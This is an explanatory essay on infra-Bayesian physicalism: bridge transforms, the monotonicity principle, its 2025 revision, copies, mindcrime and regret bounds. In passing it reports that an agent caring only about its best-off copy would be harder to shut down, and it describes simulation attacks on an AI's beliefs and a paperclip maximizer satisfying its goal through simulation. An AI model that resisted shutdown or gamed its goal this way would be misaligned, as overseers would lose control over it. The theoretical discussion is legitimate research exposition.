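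Kosoy and Appel don't require G to follow π on every possible history, because someone might run G with false memories, such as having seen a red room and raised its left hand. An agent that took responsibility for such runs could never trust its memory or learn from experience. The agent is therefore responsible for its action on a history only if the universe also ran G on every earlier part of that history and G produced the remembered actions. Sleep doesn't violate this condition, because the next observation follows the last one. Similarly, any external computer the agent uses must have returned correct outputs. The 2021 article calls this definition tentative. The only result supporting it was that the constraint depends only on what a policy does in histories it could reach.

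### What changes for the agent

An IBP agent gives much less weight than a Cartesian agent to the hypothesis that physics changes when the towel covers the camera. Describing the camera in terms of particles still takes many bits. A hypothesis could instead make the fine-structure constant depend on whether the universe runs G on a history that ends in a black frame. That might be shorter, but it has to include G, so Kosoy and Appel estimate that it adds about the length of the agent's source code. Even if G were only 1,000 bits long, the exception's weight would be about 2^-1000, compared with 2^-20 in the Cartesian example.

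The true hypothesis also gets shorter, because it doesn't have to translate particles into pixels. And the agent doesn't start out thinking it is as likely to be a clump of dust as a robot, since dust doesn't run G. Kosoy and Appel expected such an agent to learn faster but had no regret bound to prove it.

The agent can now act as if its own existence were evidence. If G runs nowhere in a hypothesis, every policy has the same loss there, so the hypothesis doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. If G runs with a probability of one in 10^30, the hypothesis has correspondingly little influence. An instruction to rerun the universe until the robot appears would no longer take just 20 bits, because it would have to describe the robot or its program.

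This also meets Hutter's demand for a way to exclude empty theories of everything. A universe that prints every binary number would look the same whatever G did, so it doesn't run G. A universe that runs every program on every input does run G, but on every history, so the agent's policy makes little difference to what happens and this hypothesis has little influence too. Kosoy and Appel concede that this argument fails for some loss functions, such as one that depends only on the agent's actions, but they consider these contrived.

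Simulation attacks remain possible, because a universe with simple laws may still contain simulators who run G. But the simulators no longer gain an advantage by writing their results into electron spins, because neither their hypothesis nor the true one needs directions to the agent's observations. Without an advantage of a hundred bits or more, the false hypothesis isn't overwhelmingly likely. Kosoy and Appel think this would make it practical to act only when the leading hypotheses agree, since the agent could include the true hypothesis among them and still be able to act.

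Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't count copies, which also weakens arguments that rely on large numbers of simulations, such as Matolcsi's and Wei Dai's. A trillion identical simulations in one universe have no more weight than one. Kosoy also conjectured, without proof, that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a version of Aumann's agreement theorem, which would mean that an AI couldn't believe it was in a simulation while its users, with the same evidence, did not.

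### Where the bits went

In IBP, the information that picks out the agent is in G, not in a bridge rule. The agent has G before it considers any hypothesis, and it applies the same bridge transform to all of them, so neither G nor the transform adds to the complexity of any hypothesis.

A Cartesian agent could in principle learn to reason like this. One of its hypotheses could be a program that simulates the physics, searches for G and outputs whatever G receives. But that program would have to contain G, and AIXI has no finite source code to include. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a powerful enough computer might overcome this problem if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program. The agent might then discover physicalism by itself, although it would still do better to start with it.

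The saving in description length also depends on the language used to write hypotheses. If that language had a short name for G, the description of the exception for the towel would be short again.

A larger worry is that the complexity of the bridge rule may return in another form, because a physicalist hypothesis must specify how computations and physics are connected. Filan asked Kosoy whether someone has to say which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a prior like Solomonoff's, which includes every possible connection as well as the possibility that there is none, and narrows these down using evidence.

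This explains how the agent could find the right connection, but not how many bits it takes to describe. Under a simplicity prior, a connection with a long description is still unlikely. If the hypothesis had to list which arrangements of transistors correspond to which programs, the list could be as long as the bridge rule it replaced. Simulators could then exploit it in the same way, by building a computer whose connection to G was especially easy to describe.

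The connection could add much less complexity to the hypothesis if it were general. Suppose the hypothesis treats the laws of physics as a program and says that the world follows that program's output. Simulating a world with a robot in it involves working out what the robot does, which involves G. General facts about how programs depend on one another might then connect G to the physical world, without a separate entry for the robot. Kosoy and Appel use this kind of connection when they describe an agent that affects the world only through the relation between its own program and the program for physics. But in 2021 they had not yet defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, so they could not calculate how much complexity the connection adds. Their claim that such hypotheses avoid the bridge-rule penalty is plausible if a short general connection exists, but they haven't shown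 that one does.

### Recovering the Cartesian case

If the world has a sharp boundary between agent and environment, IBP should give the same answers as the Cartesian model. To check this, Kosoy and Appel let Γ be the set of the agent's possible policies and Φ the set of complete histories of actions and observations. Their hypothesis combines total ignorance about the policy with the environment's usual probabilities.

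Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent sees a red room or a green one, and the agent then raises its left or right hand. There are four possible policies. If the history is "red, left", α consists of the two policies compatible with it. The universe ran G on the red room, because both policies raise the left hand there, but not on the green room, where they raise different hands.

A causal environment responds only to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in other situations. Kosoy and Appel prove that in any such environment, the universe runs exactly the computations in the history that occurs, and a selfish agent's loss for each policy is the same as in the Cartesian model. The result still holds if the agent has a computer, provided nobody uses it to simulate the agent in situations it hasn't been in.

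Without that condition, the two models can give different results. Suppose the robot is in the red room while a computer elsewhere runs the robot's program with a green room as input. A Cartesian agent counts only the room its body is in, but a selfish physicalist agent also counts the green room.

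## What the repair costs and what remains unproved

In the 2021 version of IBP, a selfish agent can never count the green room as a bad thing, however unpleasant the room is.

### Why more computation is never worse

The original bridge transform puts an upper limit on the probability that a program is *not* running, but never on the probability that it is running. In the earlier example with outcomes A and B, the probability of not running was at most 0.3.

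If the agent loses 10 units when the program doesn't run, its worst expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and it can reduce this by making the physical world depend more strongly on the program's output. If it instead loses 10 units when the program does run, the worst case is that the program always runs, and the expected loss is 10. Smashing the computer doesn't help, because the transform then implies only that the program might not be running, so the worst-case loss is still 10. Every action has the same worst-case loss, so the agent's preference that the program not run doesn't affect what it does.

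Kosoy and Appel left the limit one-sided because they wanted finer descriptions to narrow the agent's beliefs without ever contradicting them. One hypothesis may describe a room in terms of tennis balls, and a finer one in terms of atoms may reveal a computer that the first left out, so the coarse description can't rule out the program the computer is running. The agent can also never be sure it has the finest description. Kosoy told Filan that, for all a physicalist agent knows, something below the level of quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering humans.

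A designer can still write down any loss function L, but Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will act as if it had a different one:

L′(y, α) = max L(y, β), over all β ⊆ α that contain y

A smaller β means the physical facts determine the results of more computations, so L′ is the worst loss that could result if more programs were running than the agent can detect.

Kosoy explained the resulting monotonicity principle to a reader using a selfish agent with no memory and only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. Its loss function has to satisfy

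L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

The agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but no outcome can be worse than "neither" or better than "both". Suppose a designer wants an agent that hates red rooms and assigns the invented losses in the middle column below. The formula for L′ then gives the losses in the right column.

| Experiences the universe runs | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
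|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 9 | 9 |
| Green only | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer not existing to seeing only a red room, but it is indifferent between them. It also doesn't mind adding a red room to a green one.

More generally, any world is at least as good as no world, and creating another world that is cut off from this one can never do harm. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies are never bad. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for such an agent depends only on its best-off copy, so if one copy is enjoying a bath and another is in agony, the agent's loss is that of the copy in the bath. They acknowledge that such an agent would be harder to shut down.

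Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. When the same reader asked how the theory could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know".

### Four ways to respond

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They thought it most likely that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took centuries to stop thinking of human minds as special. We might then need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, which could predict, for example, which of several copies' experiences will be "mine".

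Kosoy later sketched an AI along these lines that privileges its user but not itself. Its losses can depend on what the user does and observes, and need not obey the monotonicity principle. However, each hypothesis must specify where the user's observations are in the physical world, which brings back the bridge rule and its penalty. Kosoy defends the design by arguing that if the AI came to believe a simulation hypothesis, its user would find it compelling too, though they could both be wrong.

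Another possibility was a mistake in the formalism. Kosoy and Appel saw that they could easily remove the principle by keeping only the members of the transformed belief in which as little as possible is running. They rejected this change because it would let finer descriptions contradict coarser ones, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn.

Another suggestion is to reinterpret preferences about death as beliefs about it. An agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded, it gives some weight to an afterlife and doesn't rank death as the worst possible outcome. Someone who prefers death to great suffering might do so because their prior leans towards an afterlife. This makes the behaviour fit the theory, but it misdescribes people who expect nothing after death and still prefer it to great suffering.

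The last response was to accept the principle. Kosoy and Appel thought an AI that adopted its user's preferences in this form would usually still act well. It would wrongly avoid destroying everything when the only alternative was even worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. It might also try to satisfy several users by creating a separate world for each, even if one user's world contained things that another considered atrocities. A year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to IBP and wrote that every known solution meant "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

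### The 2025 revision

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics and adopts a version of the easy fix from 2021. The new conservative bridge transform takes the output of the original transform and keeps only its maximal members, in which α is as large as possible. It then adds everything that results from swapping one compatible computational universe for another, along with all mixtures. In effect, a program counts as running only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must run.

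This removes the monotonicity principle. An agent can now believe that smashing a computer will stop a program, so it can reasonably want to smash the computer. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies instead of only the best-off one.

Under the repaired transform, learning a fact of arithmetic can raise an agent's expected loss. In one example, there is a single program, which outputs 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is definitely not running, so α is {1, 2}. An agent that knows the output is 1 concludes that the program is running, so α is {1}. The second agent started with a narrower belief but ends up with a possibility that the first had excluded. If running the program incurs a loss of 10, learning the output raises the expected loss from 0 to 10. The original transform avoids this because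 an agent that knows nothing about the output considers both the possibility that the program is running and the possibility that it isn't.

Finer descriptions cause the same problem. An agent that describes a room in terms of tennis balls may be certain that no chess program is running there, then find one when it considers the atoms.

We don't yet know whether this harms learning, as Kosoy and Appel expected. Ogren acknowledges the problem with narrower beliefs but proves nothing about learning. Kosoy thinks part of the old constraint remains, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. So although the revision allows an agent to want a program not to run, the agent may never be able to confirm that it isn't running.

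There are now two bridge transforms with different advantages, and neither follows from agreed principles. Ogren proposes looking for a list of requirements that only one transform can meet. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also questions the original definition's use of every function from Γ to Γ, however unnatural, and suggests that a modified definition might work as well.

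### Simulations and copies

Both versions of IBP assume computationalism, so a simulation of something is worth as much as the thing itself. Filan asked about a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical world, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that an IBP agent's loss function can't really distinguish them. The agent also can't want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum.

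Kosoy considers this an advantage, because how much we like trees and happy people shouldn't depend on whether the universe is made of strings or quarks. The argument is persuasive when the goal concerns people, but less so when it concerns paperclips, because a physicalist paperclip maximizer could achieve its goal by simulating a factory, which its owners would presumably consider a failure.

Simulations inside the agent's own mind count too. If the agent predicts someone's suffering by simulating that person in full detail, it has caused that suffering. Alignment researchers call this mindcrime. Under the revised theory, the agent can have a preference against mindcrime and use rough estimates instead. But an agent that avoids running computations may not learn much, so Ogren suggests letting it ignore mindcrime on one trusted computer. This would be an exception to the rule that it doesn't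 matter where a computation runs.

Identical copies still count only once. It is hard to tell one copy from two, and if probabilities were shares of copies, the odds of a coin toss could depend on an action taken after it. In another of Kosoy's examples, a fair coin toss puts a robot in state 0 or state 1. The robot can then choose an action that duplicates it if it is in state 0, or one that duplicates it if it is in state 1. Over many such robots, two-thirds of the resulting copies remember state 0 if all the robots choose the first action, but only one-third do if they all choose the second.

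Not counting copies also has a drawback. Suppose someone is about to copy an agent into one red room and 999 identical green ones. Many people would bet on seeing green, but an IBP agent concludes only that the universe will run its program on both colours. Under IBP, a thousand identical happy lives are likewise no better than one. Kosoy's two-server example shows that the boundary between one copy and two can be vague, but there can still be clear cases on either side.

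### Whether an agent could discover physicalism

Solomonoff's prior covers every computable way of predicting observations, but AIXI can't learn physicalism from experience, because AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite code to put in the physicalist hypothesis. By Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence, even a computable Cartesian agent needs a long program to be highly intelligent, so the more intelligent the agent is, the less weight it initially gives physicalism and the more data it needs to learn it.

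Conversely, a physicalist agent gives little weight to the hypothesis that a sharp boundary separates it from the world, because describing that boundary also requires specifying the agent's code. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring complexity relative to that code, which would put the two views on a roughly equal footing. But this amounts to giving the code a short name, which would also make the towel exception short to describe again.

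Kosoy conceded that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism unaided, and gave a toy example. In it, AIXI can use a computer with a halting oracle, which can tell whether any program will ever stop. AIXI is a short program on that computer, so it can state the physicalist hypothesis briefly. Real agents have finite code, which makes the objection weaker for them than for AIXI. Kosoy and Appel suspected that real agents would face a similar penalty from the size of the physical state they had to translate, but didn't calculate it. If capable agents find physicalism by themselves, designers may not need to build it in, but Kosoy told Filan that designers would still need the theory to understand what such agents will come to believe.

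### Whether instantiation is objective

IBP is supposed to remove the observer's special position, but which programs count as running depends on a hypothesis, which is somebody's belief. If the hypothesis includes 7 × 9 = 63, the transform implies that the universe has computed 7 × 9, even if the physical part of the hypothesis describes empty space. Someone who didn't know the answer would reach a different conclusion about the same empty space.

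Kosoy and Appel reply that the person who knows the answer is also part of the universe. Once an agent has learned what 7 × 9 is, its memory is a physical record of the answer, and any other agent who knows this should agree that the universe has computed 7 × 9. This reply works for universes that contain the agent but not for empty space, which has no memory to hold the record, although the agent couldn't affect such a universe anyway.

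Kosoy's conjectured agreement theorem would give a more general answer if someone proved it. If agents in the same universe had to agree about which computations the universe runs, instantiation would not depend on anyone's point of view.

Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism". Kosoy says one can even see it as a rejection of physicalism, because in this framework a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computations.

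### The missing regret bounds

Kosoy and Appel did not prove any regret bounds in 2021. Kosoy expected simple ones to hold if the agent could perform a free experiment that revealed which universe it was in. The agent should then do as well as if it had known from the start. But in 2025 Ogren still called the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest hole in IBP. The existing results also assume that the sets of programs and physical states are finite.

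Irreversible choices are one obstacle. Suppose that in one world, pressing button A gives an agent a reward of 1 forever and pressing button B gives it −1 forever, while in another world the rewards are swapped. The agent can find out which world it is in only by pressing a button, so no agent can guarantee a good result in both.

Kosoy has drafted a definition of learning that avoids this problem by requiring the agent to learn about mathematics instead of physics. During training, the agent runs whatever computations it likes on a simulator. It then writes a program that will control its behaviour in the world. Roughly, the requirement is

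Σ loss(τ) ≤ Σ [best loss(τ) + P(agent exists) · ε(N)]

Here τ is the length of the training, and the sums run over all lengths below N. The best loss is what the agent could achieve if it already knew the true hypothesis about mathematics, and ε(N) has to approach zero as N grows. The definition ignores the side effects of computations during training, including mindcrime. It also allows the agent to choose its experiments at random, because a worst-case reasoner has to assume that any predictable experiment will give misleading results. The definition specifies what a regret bound for IBP should look like, but Kosoy hasn't proved that any agent satisfies it.

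The same draft outlines a possible simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a machine that can look up the outputs of programs in two computational universes, the true one and an alternative. The machine decides whether the physical facts rule out the alternative, and it may answer yes only if it has looked up a program whose output differs between the two. A prior like this could be used to measure how many bits it takes to connect computations to physics, and so to test the claim that IBP avoids the bridge-rule penalty. The draft doesn't include such a measurement.

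### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, and Kosoy thought a good theory of naturalized induction should clear up the confusion. In the IBP version, every measurable quantity has a value, with its usual quantum probabilities, but the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how these values are correlated. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that this appeared to reproduce all the usual predictions with "only one universe", except in strange experiments on oneself.

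The detailed work gave a weaker result. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares IBP with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation has a single outcome. The two don't always agree on the probability that a given history doesn't occur, and IBP sometimes implies that several versions of the agent exist with different histories. The author therefore considers IBP a form of the many-worlds interpretation. The two approaches roughly agree at the extremes. If a history is very unlikely under Copenhagen, the highest probability IBP allows for its absence is close to 1, and if the history is very likely, that probability is close to 0.

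These results use the original bridge transform, and several of the proofs depend on the monotonicity principle. Kosoy explained that the approach works because the worst case for the agent is a "lazy" universe that runs as few computations as possible. Ogren lists quantum mechanics under the revised theory as a topic for future research, so the version of IBP that can represent ordinary human preferences has not yet been tested on it.
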